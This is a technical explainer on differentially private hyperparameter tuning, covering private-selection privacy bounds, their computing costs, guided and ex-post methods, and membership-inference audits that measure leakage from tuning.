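The formula (2 + η)ε falls below 2ε when η is negative. However, with η = −0.5, at least half of all searches consist of a single run, and Papernot and Steinke found that this choice performed very poorly. Liu and Talwar had already proved that if a procedure relies only on the candidates being private and has a reasonable chance of picking a clear winner, its guarantee cannot be much better than 2ε.

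The argument compares a dataset on which no candidate stands out with others on which one does. Suppose there are k candidates, and on a dataset D₀ each succeeds with probability about 1/√k. For each candidate i, there is another dataset on which i almost always succeeds, while every other candidate succeeds with probability only about 1/k. Between D₀ and any of these datasets, every candidate's success probability changes by a factor of about √k. The success probability of a candidate with a bound of ε can change that much if the datasets differ in about ln(√k)/ε people.

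A useful selection procedure has to pick i fairly often on the dataset where i is the clear winner. On D₀, at least one of the k candidates must have a probability of 1/k or less of being picked. For that candidate, the probability of selection has to change by nearly a factor of k, the square of √k, over the same number of people. The procedure therefore needs a bound of about 2ε.

*Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) still describes 2ε as the limit and a total just above it as achievable.

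### Rényi differential privacy and the main theorem

These results don't yet cover DP-SGD. Its noise is Gaussian, which makes some extreme outputs arbitrarily more likely on one dataset than on its neighbour, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0. Liu and Talwar extended their algorithms to runs with a positive δ, but the guarantees were weak. If each run has δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and the search makes ten runs on average, their bound for the best-so-far version, which they had not tried to optimize, gives a final δ of around 0.003.

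Papernot and Steinke work instead with Rényi differential privacy, a definition due to Ilya Mironov that limits an average of the privacy loss and not its worst case. For an algorithm A, neighbouring datasets D and D′, and a number λ > 1 called the order, the Rényi divergence is

(1/(λ − 1)) · log E[ (Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D′) = o])^(λ−1) ],

where the average is over outputs o of A(D). The algorithm is (λ, ε)-Rényi differentially private if this is at most ε for every pair of neighbours.

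The order λ determines how much weight the average gives to rare, revealing outputs. For one run in the two-outcome example, the divergence is 0.13 at order 2 and 0.40 at order 10, and it approaches the worst-case value of 0.5 as λ grows. Under Gaussian noise, the divergence grows in proportion to λ, without limit. The quantity ρ used earlier to account for Gaussian noise is the slope of this increase, so a run with a given ρ has a divergence of at most ρλ at every order. The divergences of several runs at the same order add up. This makes the definition convenient for DP-SGD, which trains in thousands of noisy steps.

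The main theorem covers a number of runs K drawn from the truncated negative binomial distribution. Suppose one run has a Rényi bound of ε at order λ and a bound of ε̂ at a second order λ̂. The whole search then has a bound at order λ of

ε + (1 + η)(1 − 1/λ̂)ε̂ + (1 + η)·ln(1/γ)/λ̂ + ln(E[K])/(λ − 1).

Each term has its own source:

- The first ε is the loss from the published model, as if it came from the only run.
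- The term with ε̂ is the loss from learning that no run did better. The factor 1 + η comes from the slope of f, as it did before.
- The term with ln(1/γ) is the price of using an average bound in that step instead of a worst-case one. It grows slowly as the search gets longer. The second order λ̂ appears only in the proof, so the developer can choose whichever value gives the smallest total.
- The last term appears because a search with E[K] expected runs can make a rare output up to E[K] times as likely as it is in one run.

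If both orders go to infinity, the last two terms vanish and the total is (2 + η)ε again.

For a run with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, converting the theorem's bound back to an ordinary ε gives the following totals. The first column of results uses ordinary composition for a fixed number of runs.

| Runs (fixed or expected) | Fixed number | Geometric | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
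| 100 | 33.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 174 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

A single run has an ε of 2.5. Under Gaussian noise, the total ε now depends on the number of runs, but when that number follows a logarithmic distribution, a hundred times as many runs adds only about 1.1. This fits Papernot and Steinke's summary that accounting for tuning may double or even triple the privacy parameter.

The Poisson distribution has a theorem of its own. With μ expected runs the bound is

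ε + μ·δ̂ + ln(μ)/(λ − 1),

where δ̂ is the δ of a single run at a small ε̂ that satisfies e^(ε̂) ≤ 1 + 1/(λ − 1). The middle term grows in direct proportion to the number of runs. The Poisson distribution is therefore attractive when δ̂ is small, which requires either very private runs or a low order λ.

The threshold algorithm also has a Rényi version, whose bound does depend on the pass rate. For the same run with ρ = 0.1, the total is about 3.8 if 10% of runs pass and 4.3 if 1% do. Because the pass rate depends on the data, a developer who wants to state such a figure needs some assurance about how low the rate could be.

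If the guarantee for each run also has a small chance δ of failing outright, that chance grows with the number of runs. Papernot and Steinke show that the final δ is at most the δ of one run times the expected number of runs. In the case where the earlier bound gave about 0.003, theirs gives 10⁻⁹.

*Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) tightens these figures by tracking how δ varies with ε instead of using Rényi divergences. It reports that its bounds allow considerably more candidates at the same privacy level, whether the number of runs follows a truncated negative binomial or a binomial distribution. The binomial can be more concentrated around its mean than the Poisson, so very short searches are rarer.

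### A learning-rate search on handwritten digits

Papernot and Steinke tested the method by tuning only the learning rate of a small convolutional network trained with DP-SGD on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The candidate learning rates ranged from 0.025 to 1 on a logarithmic scale. They kept everything else fixed, including 60 passes over the data, batches of 256 images and noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 times the clipping length. They repeated the search 500 times for the distributions they compared, and plotted the average best accuracy against the total ε of the search.

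The Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given ε. They attribute this to the search being relatively simple. When a few runs are enough to find a good learning rate, the main risk is a very short search, which the Poisson distribution almost never produces. In their calculations for harder searches, the truncated negative binomial with η = 0.5 does better, but only if the developer can accept a larger total ε, of at least 4 in their example.

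This experiment measures how well the search tunes. It doesn't test the privacy guarantee, which comes from the theorems. It is also a mild test of tuning, because it uses one hyperparameter and an easy dataset. Large models usually have several settings that interact, so stopping the search after one or two runs would hurt the result much more.

Averages over 500 searches also don't show what happens to a developer who searches once. For any η up to 1, the most likely number of runs is one, and each larger number is less likely than the one before. With the logarithmic distribution and 100 expected runs, the developer has a 15% chance of having to accept a single model trained with one randomly drawn setting. Papernot and Steinke found this an obstacle to using these distributions in practice, though they add that the differences between distributions seem fairly small, so the choice is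 unlikely to be critical.

### What the guarantees assume

Every candidate must be private, including the ones that are not selected. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) notes that the method otherwise works with any private training algorithm. The ε in the theorems must hold for every setting on the list, so if one setting uses less noise than the others, its higher ε applies to the whole search. These results don't cover tuning without privacy and then training once with DP-SGD.

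The developer must also draw the settings at random, without looking at the data or at earlier results. Papernot and Steinke point out that many developers already search at random, so this is a small change. However, a random search can miss the best setting. With 20 settings and 20 expected runs, it tries any given setting at least once with probability 63% under the Poisson distribution, 51% under the geometric and 38% under the logarithmic. A grid search with 20 runs would try them all. Methods that use earlier results to choose the next setting are often more efficient, but they require a different analysis.

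The last requirement is that the scoring also be private. If the developer scores candidates on the training data, each run uses that data twice and its ε must cover both uses. Held-out data avoids this because it contains different people, but the choice of winner can then reveal something about them. Liu and Talwar protect them by adding noise to each score. One person can change the accuracy on n held-out examples by at most 1/n, so a little noise is enough. With 10,000 examples and an ε of 0.1 per score, the noise is typically around 0.1 percentage points. Selection then doubles or triples the total ε for the held-out people, as it does for the people in the training data.

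With this approach, the developer can publish the winning model, its settings and its noisy score. *Differentially Private Preconditioned Power Iteration Method for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) applies it to an algorithm that finds the main directions of variation in a dataset. Each trial draws two settings at random from a grid, runs the private algorithm and adds Gaussian noise to the score. The privacy proof treats the settings, the result and the score as a single output.

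Other researchers still leave selection out of their stated guarantees. In the experiments in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026), the guarantees cover each trained model but not the choice of hyperparameters. The paper discloses this omission and justifies it on the grounds that the experiments illustrate a theory. It adds that anyone deploying such a system on sensitive data would need a private selection method such as Papernot and Steinke's.

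## What private selection costs in computing time, and how it has been extended

Stopping a search after a random number of runs keeps the total ε to two or three times that of one run, but the developer has to train more models on average to make up for searches that end too early. Talwar proved in *Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (2024; FORC 2025) that no general method can avoid extra computation of this kind.

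### How many runs a reliable search takes

Suppose a search fails if the released model scores below the median for a single run. Each run then has a 50% chance of being good enough, so a developer who keeps the best of T runs fails only when all T fall short, which has probability 2^(−T). Seven runs bring the failure probability below 1%, ten below 0.1%, and twenty to about one in a million.

If the developer instead stops with probability γ after each run, the failure probability over all possible search lengths is γ/(1 + γ). A 1% failure rate then takes 99 runs on average, and 0.1% takes 999. Most failures come from very short searches, since a search ends after one run with probability γ and fails half the time when it does. With the logarithmic distribution, whose bound is 2ε instead of 3ε, short searches are so common that a 1% failure rate would take more than 10^28 runs on average.

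A developer who can name the required score in advance does better, because the search can stop at the first model that reaches it. If the developer gives up with probability 1/99 after each failed attempt, the search still fails 1% of the time, but it takes just under two runs on average and has a bound of 2ε. Searches are long only on datasets where models rarely or never pass, and they average 99 runs if none pass.

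### The lower bound

Talwar's theorem covers any procedure that trains several models and releases one of them. Suppose that the procedure has three properties:

- Whenever a single run has a privacy loss bound of ε with δ = 0, the whole procedure is (cε, δ)-differentially private.
- On every dataset, it fails with probability at most β.
- On every dataset, it makes at most T runs on average, where T is at least e^ε.

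If δ is below εβ/(4·ln(4T)), then

T ≥ ¼ · (1/(8β))^(1/(4c)).

For a fixed c, the number of runs must therefore grow at least as fast as a fixed power of 1/β. When c is 3, reducing the failure probability β by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum by about 1.8, whereas without privacy it adds only ten runs.

The proof constructs a training algorithm that is hard to repeat privately:

1. Take a chain of datasets from D₀ to D₁ in which each differs from the next in one person. The chain has about ln(4T)/ε steps, which is 12 for T = 100 and ε = 0.5.
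2. Let a run on D₁ almost always produce a good model, and a run on D₀ produce one with probability at most 1/(4T). Differential privacy allows such a large difference because the probability can change by a constant factor at every step of the chain.
3. On D₀, the procedure makes at most 2T runs at least half the time, and in at least half of those cases it never sees a good model. It can release only a model that it has trained, so it releases a bad one with probability at least 1/4.
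4. The procedure is itself private, so this probability can shrink only by a limited factor at each step from D₀ to D₁. On D₁ it is still at least 1/(8·(4T)^(4c)).

Nearly every run on D₁ is good, so releasing a bad model there counts as a failure. The failure probability β is therefore at least the figure in the last step, and solving for T gives the theorem.

The theorem shows how computing time grows, but its constants are too loose to be useful at ordinary failure rates. For c = 3, it requires only 0.3 of a run at β = 1%, and more than one run only when β is below about one in 130 million. One method needs the 99 and 999 runs given above, but nobody has shown that these are the minimum.

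Talwar also shows that the same kind of bound holds even if the procedure may train on altered copies of the dataset, and even if the developer knows the required score in advance. The second result is consistent with the two-run average above, because T has to cover every dataset, including those on which almost no model passes.

### Spending more privacy to save computing time

A developer willing to accept a larger ε can use fewer runs. Talwar combines the two older methods by carrying out a fixed number of separate random-length searches and releasing the best of their winners. If there are j searches and each fails with probability β^(1/j), all of them fail with probability β. Each search has a bound of 3ε, so the total is 3jε, and the expected number of runs is roughly j·β^(−1/j). Up to constant factors in the privacy loss, this matches the lower bound over most of its range.

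Papernot and Steinke's family of distributions offers another way to make the trade, because a larger η makes short searches rarer and raises the bound to (2 + η)ε. The table gives the expected number of runs for three failure rates:

| Search | Bound when δ = 0 | 1% | 0.1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of a fixed number | ε times the number of runs | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Geometric | 3ε | 99 | 999 | 999,999 |
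| Best of two geometric searches | 6ε | 18 | 61 | 1,998 |
| Truncated negative binomial, η = 4 | 6ε | 16 | 36 | 241 |

Setting η to 4 takes fewer runs than the hybrid at the same bound, and the advantage grows as the failure rate falls. The hybrid is more useful for proving that the lower bound has about the right form. At a 1% failure rate, neither is a good choice, since seven ordinary runs have a bound of 7ε.

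Hyperparameter tuning takes many more runs, because most settings may be poor. If only one of 20 settings is good, and half of its runs reach the target, a run with a randomly drawn setting succeeds 2.5% of the time. Keeping the failure rate to 1% then takes 182 runs if the number of runs is fixed, or an average of 3,861 if it is drawn from the geometric distribution. Few developers could train that many models. With an average of 100 runs, the geometric search fails 28% of the time. Talwar proves that the factor for the number of settings is also unavoidable in general, and leaves open whether realistic assumptions about the settings would allow a search with fewer runs.

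### Tighter accounting

Other researchers have worked on the privacy side of the trade. A developer who can prove a smaller ε for the same search can afford more runs, or less noise in each. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* does this with the privacy profile of the training algorithm, a function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. If the number of runs follows the truncated negative binomial distribution with mean m, the whole search at a given ε has a δ of at most m·δ(ε̂), where

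ε̂ = ε − (1 + η)·ln( e^(ε₁) + ((1 − γ)/γ)·δ(ε₁) ).

The developer can choose whichever ε₁ ≥ 0 gives the best result. As in the Rényi theorem, the factor m accounts for rare outputs, and the amount subtracted from ε accounts for the information that no other run did better. When a single run has δ = 0, the formula reduces to the familiar (2 + η)ε.

The new bound allowed about three times as many candidates as the Rényi bound at the same privacy level in one DP-SGD configuration, taken from earlier work on accurate image classifiers. This corresponds to a small difference in ε, because ε grows slowly with the number of runs. For the run with ρ = 0.1 used in earlier examples, going from 100 to 300 expected runs adds only about 0.4 to the ε given by the Rényi bound. For DP-SGD, *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* derives a smaller upper bound on the privacy loss than the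 general one.

The profile method's second advantage is that it needs only ordinary (ε, δ) guarantees for a single run, so it covers algorithms that have no Rényi guarantee. One example is propose-test-release, which privately tests whether a dataset is well-behaved enough for a small amount of noise to suffice and returns no answer if it isn't.

Developers can also use the method to tune the noise level. All candidates must meet the same privacy limits, so a noisier candidate can train for longer. In the paper's example, candidates whose noise had a standard deviation of two, three or four times the clipping length could train for about 4,000, 10,000 or 18,000 steps, respectively.

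### Letting earlier scores guide the search

Random search wastes runs on settings that earlier results suggest are poor. Outside private training, developers often fit a statistical model to the scores so far and use it to pick the next setting. The earlier proofs don't hold for this method, because the choice of setting depends on the data.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DP-HyPO*, allow such a search but limit how far it can move away from random choice. The developer starts with a fixed probability for each setting and may update these probabilities after every run by any method. Each must stay between a lower and an upper multiple of its starting value. If the ratio of the upper multiple to the lower is r, then the chance of drawing any setting can differ by at most a factor of r between neighbouring datasets. Drawing a setting and training with it therefore has a bound of ε +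 ln r, and the whole search has a bound of

(2 + η)(ε + ln r).

When r = 1, the probabilities never change and the formula gives the bound for random search. Letting them change even a little adds a lot to ε. One of the limits that Wang and colleagues tried lets each probability range from 0.75 to 1.33 times its starting value, so r is about 1.78. When the number of runs follows a geometric distribution, this adds 1.7 to the total ε, while the chance of drawing the best of 20 settings that start out equally likely can rise from 5% to at most 6.7%.

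Guided search gave small gains in their experiments. In the first, they tuned the learning rate and clipping length of a digit classifier, with a total ε of 15 for both kinds of search. To save computing time, they trained five models for each setting and simulated the searches by adding noise to the average accuracies. With 100 expected runs, the guided search reached 94.3% accuracy and the random search 94.0%. In searches of fewer than eight runs, the guided version did slightly worse, because each of its runs had a smaller privacy budget and there were few earlier results to guide it. In a similar simulation on CIFAR-10, with a total ε of 12, the guided search had a clearer advantage, especially at around ten runs.

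They also tuned two learning rates on a company's private data, where guidance reduced the loss from 0.0123 to 0.0104 at 100 expected runs. Each run had the same privacy guarantee with or without guidance, but the guided search used extra privacy budget to make its choices, so the comparison doesn't show a gain at equal overall privacy. Guidance looks most useful for long searches over settings that interact, when each run's ε is already large enough that an extra ln r matters little.

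### Choosing the privacy level as well

All the methods so far apply a single privacy limit to every candidate. A developer may instead need a certain accuracy and want the smallest ε that achieves it. The simplest approach is to start with a small ε and double it until a model passes. If the required ε is just over 0.5, a developer who starts at 0.125 runs the algorithm at 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These add up to 1.875, nearly four times the required ε.

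Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, give a procedure whose reported loss depends on which model wins. The developer lists configurations, each with its own bound ε_i, and chooses a small extra amount ε′. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Draw a hidden whole number k, starting from zero, where each value is less likely than the one before by a factor of e^(ε′).
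2. Carry out each planned run of configuration i with probability e^(−ε_i·k), and skip it otherwise.
3. Release the best resulting model and the configuration that produced it.

If configuration i is selected, the privacy loss is at most 2ε_i + ε′, even if other candidate runs had a much larger ε.

The proof pairs each value k on dataset D with k + 1 on its neighbour D′. The value k + 1 is less likely than k by a factor of e^(ε′). Moving to k + 1 also makes the winning run less likely to take place by a factor of e^(ε_i), and the probability of that run's output can change by another factor of e^(ε_i). For any competing run with a bound of ε_j, the change of dataset can make a better result more likely by at most a factor of e^(ε_j). But moving to k + 1 makes the competing run less likely to take place by the same factor, so it is no more likely to beat the winning run than before.

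The method suits a developer with a fixed accuracy requirement and some flexibility about ε. It is less suited to a privacy guarantee made in advance, which must cover the largest ε_i on the list. A developer with an overall privacy budget can still benefit by subtracting the actual loss after each search and starting another only if the remaining budget covers the new search's worst case.

The computing cost is again a power of 1/β. If a single run of some configuration is good enough with probability p, the guarantee calls for

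(1/p) · (2/β)^(ε_i/ε′) · ln(2/β)

planned runs of each configuration, though the procedure skips many of them. For p = 0.5 and β = 1%, this is about 2,100 when ε′ = ε_i and 424,000 when ε′ is half as large. The total bound falls only from 3ε_i to 2.5ε_i.

Ghazi and colleagues tested a DP-SGD version, whose bound has extra terms, on three learning tasks. Compared with doubling, it reduced the average ε needed to reach the target from 0.55 to 0.28, from 0.38 to 0.32 and from 0.54 to 0.23. But the targets were easy, including 60% accuracy on handwritten digits and 40% on Gisette, a dataset with only two classes. The experiments also used an ε′ of 0.01 with values of ε_i from 0.1 to 1, for which the formula above would require an impossible number of runs. The results are therefore evidence about average performance on these tasks, but they do not test the reliability guarantee.

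The procedure can also do worse than doubling. In a separate experiment, the task was to estimate the number of users in as many message-board threads as possible before a fixed budget ran out. With Laplace noise, which has δ = 0, the new procedure produced 20 estimates on the smallest dataset and doubling produced 15. But with Gaussian noise, the new procedure produced about seven, compared with 17 for doubling and 29 for a method designed for such noise.

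### When a fixed number of runs is still better

For a short search, ordinary composition can be the better choice. Mohapatra, Sasy and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection*, compared it with Liu and Talwar's random stopping for DP-SGD. Even with one candidate, random stopping raised ε by a factor of 4.8 on a dataset of 5,000 records and 7.3 on one of 950,000. For the same total ε, composition allowed 14 candidates with 5,000 records and 175 with 100,000. After that initial increase, though, adding candidates to random stopping raised ε only slightly. On the smallest dataset, going from one expected candidate to 1,000 raised ε from 33 to 39.

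Those figures use the original bound for runs with a positive δ. Papernot and Steinke's later accounting removes most of the initial increase in ε from using private selection. For a run with ρ = 0.1, a geometric search with ten expected runs has the same ε as three ordinary runs, about 4.4. A search with 1,000 expected runs has an ε of 6.1, compared with 5.8 for five ordinary runs. On these figures, composition gives a smaller ε only when three to five runs are enough.

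Whether three ordinary runs are enough depends on how rare a good model is. If half of all runs are acceptable, three ordinary runs fail to produce an acceptable model 12.5% of the time, and the geometric search with ten expected runs fails 9% of the time. The geometric search therefore uses over three times as much computing on average for a small improvement. If only one run in ten is acceptable, the failure rates are 73% and 47%, and neither search is reliable. Raising the expected number of runs in the geometric search to 100 lowers its failure rate to 8%, at an ε of 5.3. Matching that rate with a fixed number of runs would take 24 runs and an ε of about 14.

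Composition also covers publishing every candidate. The developer can inspect all the models, combine several of them, or use their scores to choose the next setting, as long as the scores are private too. For a guided search of four or five runs, composition is simpler than DP-HyPO and doesn't restrict which setting comes next.

A developer can also shorten the search by choosing a training method with fewer settings to tune. Mohapatra and colleagues found that DP-SGD needed a grid of 40 combinations of learning rate and clipping length, partly because the best value of one depends on the other. A private version of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its own step sizes, worked well with its standard settings and a choice of four clipping lengths. Its best accuracy was about the same, while the total ε on the digit images fell from 3.01 to 1.14. Part of that drop comes from the accounting, since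 the researchers used composition for the four candidates and the older random-stopping bound for the 40.

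## Measuring the leakage from tuning with simulated attacks

The theorems on private selection give an upper bound on how much tuning can reveal, but the actual leakage may be far lower. In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks an algorithm many times and calculates a lower bound on ε from the success rate. Earlier audits in machine learning mostly attacked single training runs, but Zihang Xiang and colleagues attacked a whole tuning procedure in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

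### The audit as a guessing game

The game needs a dataset D and one extra record z, both known to the attacker. Each round has three steps:

1. The trainer flips a coin to decide whether to add z to D.
2. The trainer runs the whole tuning procedure and releases the winning run.
3. The attacker examines the winner and guesses whether z was in the data.

The attacker can make two kinds of error: guessing "present" when z was absent (a false positive) or "absent" when z was present (a false negative). Suppose that each happens 10% of the time. The guess "present" then has a probability of 90% with z in the data and 10% without it, a ratio of nine. The attacker computes the guess from the released output, so differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε when δ is zero. The procedure's ε must therefore be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. In general, if FP and FN are the two error rates,

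ε ≥ ln( (1 − δ − FN) / FP ),

and the same holds with FP and FN swapped.

The auditor can only estimate the error rates and must allow for chance. With 100 errors in 1,000 rounds of each kind, they can say with 95% confidence that both rates are below about 12%. This lowers the result from 2.2 to 2.0.

### Three settings with increasingly powerful attackers

Xiang and colleagues audited a search that draws its number of runs from a logarithmic distribution with a mean of about 21. Each run used a random clipping length, learning rate and number of steps. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 images of clothing, everyday objects or house numbers, and ran 2,000 rounds per audit. The experiments took more than 4,000 hours of GPU time.

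The attacker always saw every noisy update of the winning run, which is much more than a user of the final model would see. At each step, the attacker computed the gradient of z and measured how closely the noisy update pointed in the same direction. If the average over all steps was high enough, the attacker guessed "present".

The settings differed in what else the attacker controlled:

- With normal training and scoring, D was a real dataset and the winner was the model with the lowest loss on ordinary validation data.
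- With manipulated scoring, D was still real, but the attacker chose a score that favoured models on which z had left a strong mark.
- In the most extreme setting, the attacker also made D empty, so that no other examples could obscure the effect of z.

They tried two kinds of inserted record in each setting. One was an ordinary image from a different dataset, such as a handwritten digit among pictures of clothing, and the manipulated score picked the model with the lowest loss on that image. The other was an artificial example whose gradient always pushed a single weight as hard as clipping allows, and the manipulated score picked the model in which that weight had moved furthest in the expected direction.

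The artificial example was generally easier to detect. The table gives the results for it, all at δ = 10⁻⁵, with ranges that cover the different datasets and two versions of the attack:

| ε of one run | Generic bound for tuning | Normal training and scoring | Manipulated scoring | Empty dataset, manipulated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.17–1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 |
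| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 |

Controlling the score gave the attacker little advantage, and at the two higher privacy levels the results were slightly lower than with normal scoring. Emptying the dataset had a much larger effect, more than doubling the measured leakage at a per-run ε of 4.

In the most extreme setting, every result exceeds the ε of one run. That ε limits every attack on a single run, including attacks with artificial examples and empty datasets. If an attack on the tuning procedure exceeds it, the procedure does not satisfy the per-run guarantee, and a developer who reports only the per-run ε understates the privacy loss. Differential privacy has to hold for all datasets, including empty ones that nobody would train on.

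### How certain the excess is

The excess is small, however, and the auditor's choices can inflate it. The attacker needs a threshold for guessing "present". The 95% confidence applies to one threshold chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover an auditor who tries many thresholds on the same rounds and selects the highest resulting ε to report.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated audits where they knew the true privacy loss. When they picked the best threshold, the "lower bound" exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, instead of at most 5%. They then recomputed the results of five earlier papers with valid methods, such as choosing the threshold on separate rounds. The lower bounds fell by 5% to 93%, with the largest relative reductions at small ε. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods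 are overcautious.

Dorseuil and colleagues did not re-analyse the tuning audit. But Xiang and colleagues describe trying several guessing strategies on the same outputs to find the best result, and they mention no correction for doing so. A 16% reduction would bring every result in the table's last column down to the per-run ε or below.

A second experiment provides better evidence. An attacker who knows all the other training data can subtract its contribution from every update, which leaves Gaussian noise, plus a fixed shift if z was present. Averaging over the steps reduces the run to one number drawn from a Gaussian, whose mean depends on whether z was present. Xiang and colleagues simulated tuning by drawing several such numbers and releasing the largest, and repeated this ten million times.

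With the same distribution for the number of runs, the results were 1.17, 2.17 and 3.93 for per-run values of 1, 2 and 4. The first two agree with the audits of real training. The third is just below 4, so the 4.28 to 4.68 measured in only 2,000 rounds may be partly due to chance or selection. With a geometric distribution and 1,000 expected runs, the results were 1.27, 2.53 and 4.51.

One can also show by calculation that selection increases leakage here. Take a run in which z shifts the bell curve by one standard deviation, which gives an ε of 4.36 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose the developer releases the largest result from a number of runs drawn from a geometric distribution with a mean of 100. Extremely high results are then almost 100 times as likely as in a single run, with or without z, so the δ for a given ε is also almost 100 times as large. Keeping δ at 10⁻⁵ for the whole search therefore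 requires raising ε from 4.36 to 5.35, the value for a single run at δ = 10⁻⁷. This increase is much smaller than a doubling or tripling.

### An algorithm that reaches the generic bound

For some algorithms, tuning does cost almost as much as the generic bound permits. Xiang and colleagues construct one with three possible outcomes, whose probabilities depend only on whether the dataset has an even or odd number of records. Adding anyone's record therefore switches between the two columns for a single run. The last two columns show the result of keeping the best of a geometric number of runs with a mean of 1,000:

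| Outcome | One run, even | One run, odd | Search, even | Search, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10% | 27.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Middle | 0.27% | 0.10% | 0.026% | 0.0013% |
| Worst | 89.7% | 72.7% | 0.87% | 0.27% |

A single run has ε = 1. After the search, the middle outcome is 19.4 times as likely on an even dataset as on an odd one. This ratio corresponds to an ε of ln 19.4, or 2.96, just below the generic bound of 3.

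As in the earlier example with excellent, middling and poor models, the largest loss comes from the middle outcome, which is selected only if no run produces the best one. A theorem that uses only a single run's ε must hold for this algorithm, so it cannot guarantee a total much below 3ε.

DP-SGD can't behave like this, because one record can change a probability by a factor of e^ε only for rare outputs. In the example, one record raises the probability of a fairly common outcome from 10% to 27.2%. Under Gaussian noise with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, one record could raise it to at most 15.5%. The generic bound is therefore loose for DP-SGD, although it is tight for private algorithms in general.

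### A tighter bound from trade-off functions

Using this difference requires a fuller description of a run than a single pair of ε and δ. A trade-off function T provides it. For each false-positive rate a, T(a) is the lowest false-negative rate any attacker could achieve against one run.

For the run with an ε of 4.36, the values of ε and δ alone don't rule out an attacker whose false positive and false negative rates are both only 1.3%. Knowing that the noise is Gaussian gives a much stronger guarantee, since the best attacker with equal error rates is then wrong 31% of the time.

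Xiang and colleagues put the trade-off function into the analysis of private selection. As in Papernot and Steinke's proof, part of the loss depends on f′, the slope of the generating function for the number of runs K. The new bound is

ε′ + max over a of ln( f′(1 − a) / f′(T(a)) ),

where ε′ is the ε of a single run at δ/E[K]. The trade-off function limits how far one record can change the probability that a run does better, and therefore how far it can change the slope.

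For the same Gaussian run and a geometric search with 100 expected runs, ε′ is 5.35 and the second term is 3.3, for a total of about 8.7. If we knew only ε and δ, the second term would be 7.6. (The paper gives 16.5, but f′ ranges only from 0.01 to 100 here, so the term can't exceed 9.2.) The Rényi theorem gives a total of 11.2, and the method in *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* gives 9.8.

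These reductions in ε are modest, but they allow many more runs. Xiang and colleagues compared searches with roughly the same total ε under the old and new bounds. The old bound allowed about 21 runs on average, and the new one about 144. With the longer searches, test accuracy rose 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points on four image datasets.

The theorem holds for any distribution of the number of runs, but under Gaussian noise its bound is infinite when that number is fixed above one. When DP-SGD uses a random batch at each step, the trade-off function is only approximately Gaussian, and calculating it exactly is infeasible. The Gaussian approximation improves with the number of steps, but a developer who relies on it doesn't have a complete proof of the stated ε.

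Even the new bound is well above the measured leakage. For a per-run ε of 2 and 21 expected runs, the bound is 2.92, while the simulated attack measured 2.17. Xiang and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from the score. They prove that the worst-case score never ranks two different outputs equally, but nobody knows which ranking reveals the most. When they reversed the ranking within one range of outputs, the measured leakage in a longer search fell from 2.21 to 2.01, and some other ranking might raise it.

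### Whether developers can ignore tuning in practice

With normal training and scoring, the leakage measured by the attack never reached the ε of a single run. Xiang and colleagues take this as support for the common practice of counting only the final run, which they call non-rigorous, but the evidence for that inference is weak.

Their comparison is between an attack on the tuning procedure and the theoretical limit for one run. Isolating the effect of tuning would require the same attack on a single run. If the results were 0.4 for the single run and 0.54 after tuning, tuning would have increased the leakage even though both were well below 1. The audited search also differs from common practice because it draws the number of runs at random, so about one search in five consists of a single run. Most developers who ignore the privacy loss from tuning never randomize the number of runs.

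A low result can also mean that the attack was poor. An earlier audit of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 could establish only an ε below 1 for a model with a theoretical ε of 8. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, came close to 8 by using trade-off functions to interpret the attacker's error rates. In a later reproduction, Dorseuil and colleagues found that correcting for the choice of threshold lowers the result from 6.83 to 5.38, still far above 1. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that poor choices of dataset or guessing method weaken every kind of audit.

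Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, made a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on small datasets, choosing the hyperparameters using either the training data or separate data from the same population. Choosing them on separate data could reveal nothing about the people in the training data. They then attacked both sets of final models, which were trained at ε = 1, at ε = 8 or without differential privacy.

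The attacker saw only the final model's outputs and didn't know the hyperparameters. The attacker trained up to 128 imitation models, some with a given example and some without it, to learn how training on an example affects a model's confidence in it. Pradhan and colleagues compared how often the attacker correctly identified training examples at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

Tuning on the training data made no clear difference to leakage. Three comparisons showed significantly more leakage, all for models trained without privacy, but none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The private models showed no significant difference even before the correction.

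This is the best evidence that ordinary tuning leaks little about typical examples, but it is limited. The attacks on private models fell far short of the theoretical maximum at ε = 8, and an attack that can barely detect an example in the training data is unlikely to detect a small additional leak. The experiments also averaged over ordinary images, whereas Papernot and Steinke's support vector machine leaked the presence of outliers. Pradhan and colleagues warn that finding no evidence of a leak does not prove there is none.

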